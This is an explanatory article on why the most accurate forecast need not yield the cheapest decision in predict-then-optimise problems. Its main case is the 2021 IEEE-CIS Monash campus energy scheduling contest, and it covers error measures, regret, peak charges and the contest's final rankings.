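# Predict-then-optimise: why the most accurate forecast may not give the best decision, with the IEEE-CIS renewable energy scheduling challenge as the main case

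## What a forecast error measures and what a decision costs

Predict-then-optimise is a two-step method for making decisions under uncertainty. First, a forecasting model estimates unknown quantities, such as tomorrow's electricity prices, next month's demand for a product or the travel time on each road of a city. Then an optimiser, a program that searches for the cheapest decision the constraints allow, treats those estimates as true and returns a schedule, an order or a route. The decision's actual cost depends on the real prices, demand or travel times, which become known only later.

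In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) described predict-then-optimise as the standard paradigm in applied analytics. Their example is a vehicle operator who plans routes several times a day from predicted travel times. They objected that people usually train the forecasting model to predict accurately, without considering how the optimiser will use the predictions.

Much of the research since then has dealt with energy. In 2021 the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society sponsored a contest in which teams forecast the electricity use and solar output of a Monash University campus in Melbourne, then scheduled its classes and batteries to minimise cost. In *Comparison and Evaluation of Methods for a Predict+Optimize Problem in Renewable Energy*, Bergmeir, de Nijs and colleagues (2022) write that using a forecast as the "true" input to an optimiser is expedient but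 "pays little regard to the uncertainty of the forecast".

A more accurate forecast often leads to a better decision. But forecast error and the cost of a decision are different quantities, and a forecaster can reduce the error while increasing the cost.

### Measuring the forecast

A point forecast is a single predicted value for each time slot. Training a forecasting model means adjusting it to minimise a chosen quantity, the loss function, on past data. The loss function usually measures average forecast error. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the forecast and the true value, in the units of the series. The mean squared error squares each distance before averaging, so one large miss counts more than several small ones with the same total.

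Even these simple measures may not show which forecast is better. The textbook chapter *Error measures* gives an example in which demand alternates between 10 and 12 units. A flat forecast of 11 is right on average and has an MAE of 1. A forecast that alternates between 9.5 and 11.5 is always half a unit too low, but its MAE is 0.5. The chapter concludes that nobody can tell which forecast is better without knowing which one leads to better plans.

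An MAE of 15 is excellent for a series that averages 2,000 and poor for one that averages 30. To compare errors across series of different sizes, Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. It divides the forecast's MAE by the average error of a simple benchmark forecast on past data. The organisers of the Monash contest used a seasonal benchmark, which repeats the value from one seasonal cycle earlier:

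`MASE = average |forecast − truth| ÷ average |past value − value one season before it|`

A MASE of 2 means the forecast's errors are about twice as large as the benchmark's errors on the past data. If the benchmark misses by 40 kW on a lecture building and by 2 kW on a solar roof, a MASE of 1 represents 40 kW of error for the building and 2 kW for the roof. Averaging the MASE scores gives these errors equal weight, even though they affect the electricity bill differently.

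### Measuring the decision

The decision cost is what a decision costs once the true values are known. Some of that cost is nobody's fault, since a week of high prices is expensive however well the buyer plans. Regret removes this part by subtracting the cost of the best decision that perfect knowledge would have allowed:

`regret = c(x*(forecast), truth) − c(x*(truth), truth)`

Here c(x, truth) is the cost of decision x under the true values, and x* is the decision the optimiser returns for a given input. Regret is never negative, and is zero whenever the forecast leads to a decision that costs the same as the best one.

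Suppose a buyer needs one megawatt-hour of electricity and can buy it in either of two time slots. The true prices are $50 and $52.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | MAE | Slot bought | Price paid | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prices | $50 | $52 | 0 | 1 | $50 | $0 |
| Forecast A | $70 | $80 | 24 | 1 | $50 | $0 |
| Forecast B | $52 | $51 | 1.5 | 2 | $52 | $2 |

Forecast A is far off on both prices, with a mean absolute error (MAE) sixteen times that of Forecast B. Yet a buyer who follows Forecast A chooses the cheaper slot, while one who follows Forecast B chooses the more expensive slot.

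Forecast B costs the buyer only $2, and the loss could not have been much larger. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial, gives a general bound for problems of this kind: regret cannot exceed the size of the prediction error multiplied by the size of the change in the decision. In the buyer's case, regret therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two absolute errors, which is $3 for forecast B and $48 for forecast A. High accuracy does protect the buyer from large losses here, but it cannot rank the two forecasts, because the bound is very loose for forecast A, which could have lost up to $48 but lost nothing.

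The same problem can arise in real markets. *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (2026), a paper on battery storage, points out that a price forecast can have a low MAE and still get the order of cheap and expensive slots within a day wrong. A battery earns money by charging in cheap slots and discharging in expensive ones, so the paper proposes judging forecasts by Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the number of pairs of slots in the right order with the number in the wrong order. Forecast A scores +1 on this measure, the best possible, and forecast B scores −1, the worst.

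Putting the prices in the right order is not always enough for a good decision either. Suppose the owner of an empty battery that loses a tenth of whatever it stores uses the same two forecasts. With forecast A, the owner buys a megawatt-hour in slot 1 for $50, expecting to sell 0.9 of it at $80, but sells at $52 and receives $46.80, a loss of $3.20. With forecast B, the owner expects no profit from trading, doesn't trade, and has no regret. The prices and forecasts are the same as before, but the ranking of the forecasts has reversed because the decision is different. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (2026) similarly warns that a forecast that performs well for a one-hour battery may not do so for a two-hour or four-hour one.

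### Errors that leave the decision alone

Forecast A's errors did no harm because they did not change what the buyer did. When the optimiser picks from a finite list of options, each option is best for a whole region of possible forecasts. The forecast can change a lot within a region without affecting regret, but regret can jump at the border between two regions. *PolyStepOR* (2026) states that large errors may leave the decision unchanged, while small errors near a boundary can raise its cost substantially.

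Some forecast errors are harmless. If the buyer multiplied both of forecast A's prices by ten, the cheaper slot would still be cheaper. Adding $100 to both prices wouldn't change the decision either, because the buyer must purchase a fixed total and so only the price difference matters. In *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) split the prediction error for a broad class of smooth problems into a part that can shift the decision and a part that the constraints cancel, at least while the same constraints remain binding. Of forecast A's errors of $20 and $28, the shared $20 cancels. The remaining $8 exaggerates the true gap between the slots, so the buyer still chooses the cheaper one.

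MAE and squared error penalise all of this. Removing a shared $20 error greatly improves the forecast's score but does not lower the bill.

### Errors whose direction or timing matters

Absolute and squared error treat an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size alike, but most businesses need to distinguish between them. *Balancing Accuracy and Costs in Cross-Temporal Hierarchies* (2024) describes energy producers who must declare in advance how much they will deliver over the next eight hours. If they produce less than they declared, they face fines. If they produce more, they usually cannot use the surplus, so they lose the revenue from it. These two losses may differ even when the forecast errors are the same size.

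The textbook example is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders newspapers before knowing the day's demand. Suppose each copy costs $2 to order and each missed sale costs $10. Liu's tutorial shows that the best order is the level that demand stays below with probability (10 − 2)/10, or 80%. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 copies, the seller should order 80. The mean, 50, is the best possible forecast by expected squared error, but ordering 50 copies costs $225 a day on average, counting missed sales, while ordering 80 costs $180.

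A forecast that predicts a spike at the wrong time can have a larger error than one that misses the spike altogether. Suppose a building draws 10, 10, 30 and 10 kW over four half-hours. A forecast with the right size of spike but half an hour early is 20 kW too high in the second slot and 20 kW too low in the third, so its MAE is 10 kW. A flat forecast of 10 kW has an MAE of only 5 kW. Forecasters call this the double penalty, and *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) treats it as a known weakness of pointwise error measures for household and local demand. In weather forecasting, *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) links it to the unrealistically smooth forecasts of models trained on squared error, since flattening a storm adds less error than putting it in the wrong place.

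Whether the early spike is the better forecast depends on the decision. An operator who can discharge a battery as soon as the load rises gains a lot from knowing that a 30 kW spike is coming. But if the schedule is fixed in advance, the battery would discharge half an hour too early and the operator would be billed for the full spike.

### Costs that are not linear

The buyer's cost is linear in the unknown price, so each extra dollar on the price of the chosen slot adds one dollar to the bill. Many large electricity users also pay a peak charge based on their highest load of the month. In the Monash contest, this charge grew with the square of the monthly maximum.

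Suppose a site pays an energy charge and a peak charge, knows its electricity prices, always draws some power from the grid, and has to forecast only its own base load. The energy charge on that base load is then the same under every schedule, so a forecast error can affect the choice of schedule only through the peak charge. Because of that charge, even an exactly correct forecast of the average load can lead to a poor schedule.

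In a simple example, a site must run a 30 kW task in one of three slots. The base load will spike to 100 kW in either the first or second slot, with equal probability, and will be 40 kW in the other. In the third slot it is always 75 kW. The exact mean forecast is therefore 70, 70 and 75 kW. Using this forecast, the optimiser puts the task in the first slot, for a planned peak of 100 kW, because the third slot would give 105 kW.

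The spike actually hits the first slot half the time, which makes the peak 130 kW. The other half of the time, the peak is 100 kW. The average peak is therefore 115 kW, whereas choosing the third slot would have kept the peak at 105 kW every time. The mean forecast had two moderate slots, a pattern that cannot occur on any actual day.

### When accuracy is enough

There is an important class of problems in which none of this happens. If the cost is linear in the unknown quantity, and the set of allowed decisions does not depend on that quantity, then the exact conditional mean gives the best decision available. The conditional mean is the average of the unknown quantity given everything the forecaster can observe. The proof takes one line. For a buyer who takes x₁ units in slot 1 and x₂ in slot 2:

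`average of (price₁·x₁ + price₂·x₂) = (average price₁)·x₁ + (average price₂)·x₂`

The left side is the average cost of the decision, and the right side is what the optimiser minimises when it receives the mean prices. The two are equal, so the spread and shape of the price distribution make no difference. "Best" means lowest cost on average. Some regret will remain on most days, because even a perfect forecast of the mean prices doesn't determine which slot will be cheaper that day.

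Squared error is smallest when the forecast equals the mean, so in this setting the forecaster and the buyer want the same forecast. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove a version of this result for cases where only one decision is optimal under the mean, and Lee and colleagues write that accuracy and decision quality are "not inherently at odds". The result deserves more weight than it sometimes gets in this literature, where papers tend to open with cases in which accurate forecasts lead to poor decisions.

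It is also easy to lose, for example by training on the wrong measure of accuracy. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that the forecast with the lowest mean absolute error (MAE) is the median, the value that the outcome exceeds half the time. For a lopsided quantity, the median can be far from the mean. If a slot costs $40 nine days in ten and $300 on the tenth, the forecast with the lowest MAE is $40, but the mean is $66. A buyer who could instead pay a fixed $50 would choose the slot based on that forecast and pay $16 more on average.

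In Gneiting's simulation, one forecaster predicted the true conditional mean of a volatile asset's value each day, and another always predicted 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the constant prediction had a slightly lower absolute error than the conditional mean (0.96 against 0.97) but a clearly higher squared error (7.61 against 5.07).

When the constraints depend on uncertain demand or supply, a plan that works for the average may be impossible in many of the actual outcomes. Liu's tutorial recommends estimating the whole distribution in such cases, unless the problem has a special structure, like the newsvendor's, that lets a single number replace it.

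Real forecasting models are approximations, so they have to be wrong somewhere, and where they are wrong can affect the decision. Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with 20 data points and two roads whose costs follow curves, to which they fit straight lines. The lines with the smallest squared error run close to the data but cross in the wrong place, so a driver who relies on them takes the wrong road in every case between the false crossing and the true one. Lines chosen for low regret fit the data very poorly but pick the right road for all 20 points. In Liu's version, one road has a fixed cost and the other's cost depends on conditions such as the weather. The least-squares fit puts the switch between roads at a value of about 4, but it should be at about 1.

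Training on squared error spreads a model's limited flexibility over all the data, including regions where the choice of road is obvious, but only errors near the crossing can lead the driver to choose the worse road. Both examples are toys, built to show the effect as clearly as possible. If a model had enough flexibility and data to follow the curves, its predictions would cross in nearly the right place, and training on regret would improve the decisions little.

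### Three ways to respond

Stochastic optimisation accounts for uncertainty by giving the optimiser several scenarios, each a possible course of the unknown series. The optimiser then looks for the decision with the lowest average cost across them. Büyüktahtakın (2026), in *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, writes the objective as the sum of each scenario's cost multiplied by its probability. With the two possible spikes as scenarios for the site with the 30 kW task, the optimiser would choose the third slot, which gives an average peak of 105 kW instead of 115 kW.

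Robust optimisation selects the decision with the lowest worst-case cost over a set of scenarios. For the same site, it also selects the third slot, where the worst peak is 105 kW rather than 130 kW. The two methods give different answers if the spike falls in the second slot nine times in ten. Stochastic optimisation then selects the first slot, because putting the task there gives an average peak of 103 kW. Robust optimisation still selects the third, because the first can lead to a peak of 130 kW.

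Decision-focused learning instead trains the forecasting model on the decision cost, or on a substitute that is easier to compute, so that the model is most accurate where errors would most affect the decision. This is most attractive when the model is too simple for the data, as in the example of the straight lines and the two roads. Liu points out that when the model already has the right form, this approach can need more data than ordinary training on forecast error to reach the same quality of decision, because the decision cost ignores much of the information in the data.

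## The Monash campus scheduling task

Teams in the Monash contest had to plan a month of activities and battery use at the university's Clayton campus. The organisers then calculated what each schedule would have cost under the actual loads that the campus's meters recorded.

Teams received past readings, taken every 15 minutes, of demand at six buildings and output from six rooftop solar installations. Two of the buildings had about five years of data, while the other ten series were much shorter.

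The series differ greatly in size. *How to predict and optimise with asymmetric error metrics* (Abolghasemi and Bean, 2022), written by two of the entrants, reports an average demand of 518 kW for the largest building, Building 3, and 230 kW for Building 0, but just over 1 kW for Building 4. The six solar installations together average less than 15 kW, under 2% of what the buildings use. The schedule depends only on the net load, which is total building demand minus total solar production, so Building 3 affects it far more than all the solar installations combined.

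The forecasting prize depended on a team's average MASE across the twelve series, with the value from 28 days earlier as the benchmark forecast. Six of the series were for solar roofs, so solar made up half the weight in the score.

### Phases, entries and prizes

From 1 July to 11 October 2021, teams practised planning for October 2020, using data up to the end of September 2020. A public leaderboard showed the exact cost and forecast error of each submission. The organisers then released the October readings and ten new scheduling problems, and teams had three weeks to plan for November 2020. In this deciding phase, the leaderboard showed only whether an entry did better or worse than a sample solution, so teams could not tune their entries to the test data.

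The practice phase also exposed faults in the organisers' software. Bergmeir (2021), the contest's chair, records in *IEEE-CIS Technical Challenge on Predict+Optimize for Renewable Energy Scheduling* that a participant found the evaluation code adding solar output to demand instead of subtracting it. The correction changed the costs slightly but not the order of the leaderboard, which is unsurprising because solar output is so small. A few days later the organisers fixed a time-zone error that had put the high daytime loads in the middle of the night.

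The competition had 49 participants, according to the published version of the organisers' paper, *Predict+Optimize Problem in Renewable Energy Scheduling* (Bergmeir, de Nijs and colleagues, 2025). Each phase had 36 participants, 23 of whom took part in both. About half attempted only the forecasts because the scheduling problem was so difficult.

Of the US$20,000 in prizes, $18,000 went to the seven best scheduling entries and $2,000 to the most accurate forecast. For the scheduling prizes, a team's rank by cost made up three-quarters of its final score. The rest came from its ranking by a committee of eight academics, who read a four-page report on each shortlisted method. A team could submit one forecast for the forecasting prize and use a different one for its schedule, which complicates any comparison between accuracy and cost.

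### Classes, one-off activities and batteries

Each scheduling problem, or instance, listed the available rooms and the activities that needed them. Each activity had a duration and a power draw, and needed one to three rooms, either all small or all large. The organisers generated the activities at random, so the timetable was artificial, but the underlying building loads were real.

Recurring activities represent lectures and other classes. The schedule must include all of them, between 9:00 and 17:00 on weekdays. Each must take place at the same time and in the same buildings every week. The November plan covered four full weeks, so a class at 10:00 on Tuesday adds its load to four Tuesdays, and the Tuesday with the highest load may set the monthly peak.

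Some classes must come after others. If a laboratory session depends on a lecture, the lecture has to take place on an earlier weekday. A chain of five such classes has to run in order from Monday to Friday, with one class each day.

One-off activities, such as experiments, are optional and can take place at night or at weekends. Each earns the university a payment, minus a penalty if it takes place outside office hours. In the organisers' sample file, one activity is worth $2,000 and has a penalty of $1,500, so it would bring in $500 on a Saturday. If a one-off activity depends on another, the other must also take place, on an earlier day. Limmer and Einecke (2022), who placed third, argue in *An Efficient Approach for Peak-Load-Aware Scheduling of Energy-Intensive Tasks* that it hardly makes sense to add one-off activities during office hours, even though this avoids the penalty, because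 they would raise the peak load.

The campus also had two batteries. In each 15-minute slot a battery could charge at full power, discharge at full power or stay idle. Limmer and Einecke give the capacity, power and efficiency of each, from which the other columns follow:

| | Capacity | Power | Efficiency | Draw while charging | Supply while discharging | Time to fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
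| Battery 1 | 150 kWh | 75 kW | 85% | 81 kW | 69 kW | 2 hours |
| Battery 2 | 420 kWh | 60 kW | 60% | 77 kW | 46 kW | 7 hours |

Efficiency here is the share of purchased energy that the battery returns. Battery 2 loses 40%, so storing power in it lowers the energy bill only if the price at the time of use is at least two-thirds higher than the purchase price. Both batteries can also reduce the peak. If they start full, together they can cut the load by about 116 kW for two hours, after which Battery 1 is empty.

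### Why the best schedule is hard to find

Each phase had ten instances. Five were small, with 50 recurring and 20 one-off activities each, and five were large, with 200 recurring and 100 one-off activities each.

Even a small instance has an enormous number of possible timetables. A two-hour class can start at any of 25 times on each weekday, or 125 times in the week. Fifty such classes have 125⁵⁰ combinations of start times, or about 10¹⁰⁵, before the room and precedence rules exclude any.

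This kind of timetabling, a version of the resource-constrained project scheduling problem, is hard because no known method reliably finds the best timetable quickly among the huge number of options. A route planner also has a vast number of possible routes, but it can find the shortest one quickly. For timetabling, even determining whether a valid timetable exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly for every instance, and most computer scientists expect that none will.

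That result concerns the worst case, and randomly generated instances can be much easier. The organisers therefore designed theirs to be difficult. They drew up a valid timetable, added precedence rules that it already satisfied, then set the number of rooms to the most its recurring classes used at any one time. This guaranteed that a solution existed but left little spare space. The small instances were comparable in size to standard test problems that solvers now handle easily. The large ones had nearly three times as many activities as the biggest problem in that collection.

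Most teams wrote at least part of the task as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here a variable might be 1 if a class starts at 10:00 on Tuesday and 0 otherwise. A solver first allows fractions, which makes the problem much easier and gives a lower limit on the cost. It then sets individual variables to 0 or 1, solves the resulting smaller problems, and discards any that cannot beat the best schedule found so far. The difference between the cost of that best schedule and the proven lower limit is the optimality gap.

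Allowing fractions makes the early limits too optimistic. If a class draws 30 kW, the solver can initially place a tenth of it at each of ten different times, adding only 3 kW to each. No real timetable can do this, so the solver has to examine many more cases before it can prove that a schedule is close to the best. The peak charge makes the problem harder because it depends on the highest load in the whole month. The solver cannot find the best schedule for each day separately, since the acceptable load on one day depends on the highest load on all the others.

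### How the electricity bill works

The organisers scored each schedule with this formula, in Australian dollars:

`cost = Σ (0.25 · Pₜ · eₜ ÷ 1000) + 0.005 · (max Pₜ)² − Σ (value − penalty if outside office hours)`

The first term is the cost of energy. Pₜ is the campus's load on the grid in slot t, in kilowatts, after accounting for solar production and battery use. The wholesale price eₜ is in dollars per megawatt-hour. Multiplying Pₜ by 0.25, the length of a slot in hours, gives energy in kilowatt-hours, and dividing by 1,000 converts it to megawatt-hours.

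The second term is the peak charge, and the third subtracts the payments for the one-off activities in the schedule.

Suppose the highest load of the month is 2,000 kW, which gives a peak charge of 0.005 × 2,000², or $20,000. An unforeseen 100 kW in the same time slot would raise the peak to 2,100 kW and the charge to $22,050, an increase of $2,050 before counting the cost of the extra energy.

If the same 100 kW arrives in a quiet slot, when electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour, the mean absolute error (MAE) is the same as at the peak, but the 0.025 megawatt-hours used cost only $1.25. The 100 kW would have to continue for 410 hours, more than half the month, to cost as much as it did at the peak.

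Because the charge rises with the square of the peak, the cost of a mistake also depends on how high the peak is. With a peak of 1,000 kW, another 100 kW adds $1,050 instead of $2,050. Once one slot has set a very high peak, the load in every other slot can rise to that level without increasing the charge. A large outlier in the October practice data had this effect.

Teams knew the electricity prices in advance, so a forecast could improve the schedule only by helping to keep peak load down. Underestimating the load in a busy slot is especially risky because the optimiser may then put more activities there.

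Suppose a 100 kW class can go in a busy slot with a base load of 1,900 kW or in any of several quiet slots with a base load of 1,800 kW. The best choice is a quiet slot, which keeps the peak at 1,900 kW. If the forecast for the busy slot is 150 kW too low, that slot appears to have the lowest load, so the optimiser puts the class there. The peak then reaches 2,000 kW, for a regret of $1,950. If the forecast is 150 kW too high, the class still goes in a quiet slot and there is no regret. Overestimating the load in one quiet slot also causes no regret, because the others are still available. That error would matter if there were only one quiet slot, so the asymmetry depends on having alternatives.

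Abolghasemi and Bean know of no real tariff with a squared charge. They defend it as a rough model of what a peak costs the electricity system, since losses in power lines grow with the square of the current. That makes it a reasonable test case, but the dollar figures above are not estimates of what a real customer would pay.

### An earlier contest with unknown prices

A European research project called ICON ran a similar contest in 2014, which closed on 17 August according to ICON's *Events* page. Entrants scheduled computing jobs in a data centre without knowing the day's electricity prices, and the organisers judged the schedules at the actual prices. The rules in *Energy-Cost Aware Scheduling/Forecasting Competition* (Simonis, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2014) let people supply a schedule, a price forecast or both. Anyone who supplied only a forecast used the organisers' scheduler, so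 these forecasts could be compared by cost without differences in scheduling skill affecting the results. The winning scheduling method built an initial schedule with simple rules, then tried small changes to it using late acceptance hill climbing. This technique accepts a change if the new schedule is at least as good as the one from a fixed number of steps earlier, so the schedule can get temporarily worse on the way to a better one.

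Simonis and colleagues warned entrants that a forecast with a low error might not produce a cheap schedule, and their sample data show why. The supplied price forecast for 19:00 on 31 March 2014 was about €290 per megawatt-hour, but the actual price was €91. The forecast for 21:00 was €45, but the actual price was €92, the highest of the day. The first error is more than four times as large, but the second is more likely to raise the cost of the schedule, because it makes the most expensive part of the day look cheap.

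Still, the data-centre problem was simpler in one respect, because its cost was linear in the unknown prices. An exact forecast of the average prices would therefore have been enough to find the best decision. At Monash the unknown was the load, and because of the peak charge, even an exact forecast of the average load might not have led to the best schedule.

### What the organisers simplified

Teams planning for November 2020 had that month's actual weather and electricity prices. Bergmeir argues that this was close to practice, because an operator usually plans one day ahead and could have good forecasts of both. The argument is stronger for weather than for prices, since the Irish price forecast in ICON's sample data was far off.

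In another way, the task was harder than real scheduling, because teams had to fix the battery plan for the whole month in advance. An operator would normally revise the plan every day using the latest readings, but the organisers could not release the November data day by day. Limmer and Einecke point out that the load late on 31 October is little help in predicting the load at the same time on 20 November. Teams also could not change the plan after an unexpectedly high load early in the month.

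COVID-19 restrictions also changed the load of several buildings from April 2020, including the two largest, so the long records from earlier years were a poor guide to November. About a third of all readings were missing or faulty. The organisers counted missing November readings as zero load when they calculated the cost of a schedule.

All ten November instances used the same building and solar readings, so the challenge tested the optimisers on ten sets of activities but the forecasts on only one month of net load.

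## What the final rankings show about accuracy and cost

Richard Bean, an energy researcher at the University of Queensland, submitted the most accurate forecast for November, but his schedules were only the second cheapest. Rasul Esmaeilbeigi and Mahdi Abolghasemi had the cheapest schedules and the second most accurate forecast. Bergmeir and colleagues give these results for the seven shortlisted teams, with costs in Australian dollars added up over the ten instances:

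| Team | Energy cost | MASE, all twelve series | Average MAE per building | Average MAE per solar roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esmaeilbeigi and Abolghasemi | $328,359 | 0.744 | 18.3 kW | 1.31 kW |
| Bean | $335,107 | 0.646 | 17.4 kW | 0.95 kW |
| Limmer and Einecke | $339,160 | 0.856 | 21.5 kW | 1.28 kW |
| EVERGi | $340,726 | 0.807 | 18.8 kW | 1.36 kW |
| QSZU-PolyU | $342,810 | 0.775 | 16.5 kW | 1.44 kW |
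| FRESNO | $357,210 | 1.870 | 20.6 kW | 5.64 kW |
| Stratigakos | $363,168 | 0.847 | 21.2 kW | 1.50 kW |

The most expensive of the seven entries cost $34,809 (about 11%) more than the cheapest. Limmer and Einecke came third on cost even though five of the other six teams had a lower MASE. QSZU-PolyU had the third-best MASE but came fifth on cost.

### How the committee changed the order

The final placings differ slightly from the cost order because the committee's ranking counted for a quarter of the result. Its members rated each method from 1 (excellent) to 6 (poor), and the organisers ranked the teams by their average rating. Adding 0.75 times the cost rank to 0.25 times the committee rank, with the lowest score winning, gives the published order:

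| Team | Cost rank | Committee rating | Committee rank | Final score | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esmaeilbeigi and Abolghasemi | 1 | 2.12 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Bean | 2 | 3.00 | 3= | 2.25 | 2 |
| Limmer and Einecke | 3 | 3.12 | 5 | 3.50 | 3= |
| EVERGi | 4 | 2.75 | 2 | 3.50 | 3= |
| FRESNO | 6 | 3.00 | 3= | 5.25 | 5 |
| QSZU-PolyU | 5 | 3.29 | 7 | 5.50 | 6 |
| Stratigakos | 7 | 3.14 | 6 | 6.75 | 7 |

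The organisers wanted to reward methods that would work elsewhere over methods tailored to this data and scoring system, which is reasonable for a research contest. As a result, FRESNO finished ahead of QSZU-PolyU even though its schedules cost $14,401 more. The ranking by cost is therefore the one to compare with forecast accuracy.

### How much seven teams can show

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With d as the difference between a team's two ranks and n as the number of teams, the formula is:

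`rank correlation = 1 − 6 · Σd² ÷ (n · (n² − 1))`

The squared differences between the teams' MASE and cost ranks add up to 20, so the rank correlation is 1 − 120/336, or about 0.64. The more accurate teams tended to have cheaper schedules. But with only seven teams, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 7% of the time.

Mistakes by two teams also affect the rank correlation. FRESNO submitted a faulty solar forecast, and Bergmeir and colleagues expect that a corrected one would have brought the team's MASE close to the 0.78 it achieved in the practice phase. EVERGi accidentally used only one of the two batteries and would otherwise have come second on cost. With both mistakes corrected, the rank correlation falls to 0.43.

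The separate solar and building errors are a stronger reason for caution. Across the seven teams, the rank correlation with cost is 0.86 for solar accuracy but only 0.32 for building accuracy as measured by MAE. Taken literally, this would mean that a team should improve its solar forecast first.

The solar errors are too small for that to be right. Excluding FRESNO, the best and worst solar forecasts differ by less than 0.6 kW per roof, or about 3 kW over all six roofs. Even adding 5 kW to a 2,000 kW peak would raise the peak charge by only $100, or $1,000 over ten instances. A more likely explanation is that teams with more skill or time made better solar forecasts and also built better schedules. These differences in skill or time could also explain some or all of the 0.64.

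### The organisers' wider comparison

Bergmeir and colleagues also plotted forecast error against cost for every November entry that beat their sample solution on both measures. In this larger group, they found very little correlation between the accuracy of solar forecasts and cost. The correlation was higher for building demand, and higher for MAE than for MASE.

The paper warns that its fitted straight lines do not represent the data well. Leaving out entries that did badly on either measure also tends to make a correlation look weaker than it is across the whole field. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from the cost formula, since most of the net load comes from two buildings.

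Buildings 0 and 3 account for 92% of the demand, based on the averages that Abolghasemi and Bean report, but they are only two of the twelve series in the MASE score. Bergmeir and colleagues describe solar output as roughly a tenth of the building load. That may be true around noon on a sunny day, but the average share is well below that.

Suppose the seasonal benchmark misses by 50 kW on Building 3, the largest, and by 0.5 kW on Building 4, the smallest. Reducing the error on Building 4 by 0.25 kW would lower a team's overall MASE by about 0.04. The same gain from Building 3 would require reducing the error there by 25 kW. Both improvements count equally toward the forecasting prize, but only the one for Building 3 could noticeably improve the schedule.

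Bean (2022) reports in *Methodology for forecasting and optimization in IEEE-CIS 3rd Technical Challenge* that he reduced his MASE on the October data from 0.632 to 0.517 during the three-week deciding phase. About a quarter of that reduction came from removing readings below 0.05 kW from one solar roof's record. The roof produces a few kilowatts on average, so this improvement in accuracy can hardly have affected the electricity bill.

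FRESNO reported that forecasts with a MASE of 1.00 and 1.87 led to schedules with very similar costs. The team attributed this to its scheduling method, which spreads the load as evenly as it can and so does not need a very accurate forecast. But if most of the difference in MASE came from the fault in its solar forecast, the small size of the solar output would be enough to explain the similar costs.

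MAE fits the cost better because it is in kilowatts, so a 10% error on Building 3 counts for far more than a 10% error on Building 4. The MAE of the net load fits better still, because it measures error in the series that the optimiser uses. Errors on different buildings partly cancel when added. QSZU-PolyU's average errors on the six buildings add up to 99 kW, but Abolghasemi and Bean calculate that its net load forecast had an MAE of 68 kW. That was the lowest MAE among the six shortlisted forecasts they could obtain, ahead of Bean's at 78 kW, and they attribute it to an accurate forecast for Building 3.

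QSZU-PolyU nevertheless came fifth on cost. This may be partly because it scheduled with a simple local search that makes random changes to a valid timetable. Another possible reason is that even the MAE of the net load weights every time slot equally, while the peak charge depends on only one slot.

Bean found one slot in October where the actual load was 260 kW above his final forecast. Spread over the month's 2,976 slots, that error adds less than 0.1 kW to the MAE. If the extra load had raised a 2,000 kW peak to 2,260 kW, it would have added $5,538 to the peak charge.

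### The outlier in the practice month

Accuracy seemed to matter even less in the practice phase. Esmaeilbeigi and Abolghasemi had the cheapest October schedules, at $439,071, with a forecast MASE of 0.982. Bean's forecasts were more accurate, with a MASE of 0.632, but the schedules cost $446,416. Between July and October, the best MASE on the leaderboard fell by 44%, from 1.14 to 0.63, while the lowest cost fell by only 3%.

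Bean writes that some competitors had winning results with a poor forecast or none. He thinks the best approach in that phase was probably to ignore the forecast and spread the activities as evenly as possible over the working week.

Two days after releasing the October readings, the organisers announced that a participant had found a large outlier in them. Bergmeir said the outlier was probably why forecasts had seemed to influence the schedules so little. Bean believes it was four consecutive readings of 1,744.1 kW in Building 0, more than seven times that building's average.

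An hour of very high load can hide the value of a better forecast. Suppose the outlier brings the whole campus to 2,300 kW. In the other slots, a team with a good forecast has a peak of 1,900 kW, while a team with a poor forecast has a peak of 2,200 kW. Both pay a peak charge of $26,450. Without the outlier, the first team would pay $18,050 and the second $24,200, so the better forecast would save $6,150.

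Bergmeir confirmed that the November data contained no such outlier and expected forecasts to matter more in the deciding phase. But Bergmeir and colleagues write that the activities in the November instances added much less load than those in October, which made the peak charge less important. They think this partly hid the effect of forecast accuracy on cost, so November was a fairer test than October but still not a very sensitive one.

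### Different teams, different schedulers

The leaderboard compares whole entries, each with its own forecast and scheduling method, so it can't show how one team's scheduler would have performed with another team's forecast.

Teams did not have to submit the forecast they had used for scheduling, so a point on the organisers' plot may also pair the cost of a schedule based on one forecast with the error of a different forecast. The winning team planned for six forecasts at once but has only one MASE on the leaderboard.

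Bean saw "little correlation" between accuracy and cost on the final leaderboard. He suggested that access to a commercial solver and high-performance computing might have mattered more, since the forecasts took only minutes on a single computer.

Computing power is a more plausible explanation for the cost order than the solver alone, because six of the seven shortlisted teams used Gurobi for at least part of the task. Bean ran his schedules on a university cluster, while FRESNO and Stratigakos, who had the highest costs on the shortlist, used ordinary computers. FRESNO also left out the one-off activities, a difference in method unrelated to computing power or forecasting.

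Esmaeilbeigi and Abolghasemi reported an optimality gap of nearly 2.5% for the best schedules, so schedules up to that much cheaper might have existed for the same forecasts. That gap is larger than the 2% difference in cost between first and second place.

Bergmeir and colleagues say in the abstract of the published version of their paper that the contest demonstrates that the most accurate point forecast does not necessarily give the best result after optimisation. The general claim is true, and an example with one buyer choosing between two time slots is enough to show it. But the contest is weaker evidence for the claim than the abstract suggests, because the leaderboard doesn't show whether the winners would have achieved an even lower cost with Bean's forecast than with their own.

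### A poorly matched measure or an irrelevant forecast

A weak correlation between MASE and cost could mean that forecast accuracy does not matter for this problem, or that it matters but MASE measures the wrong kind. An organisation that mistakes the second for the first may stop improving its forecasts when it only needs to change how it scores them.

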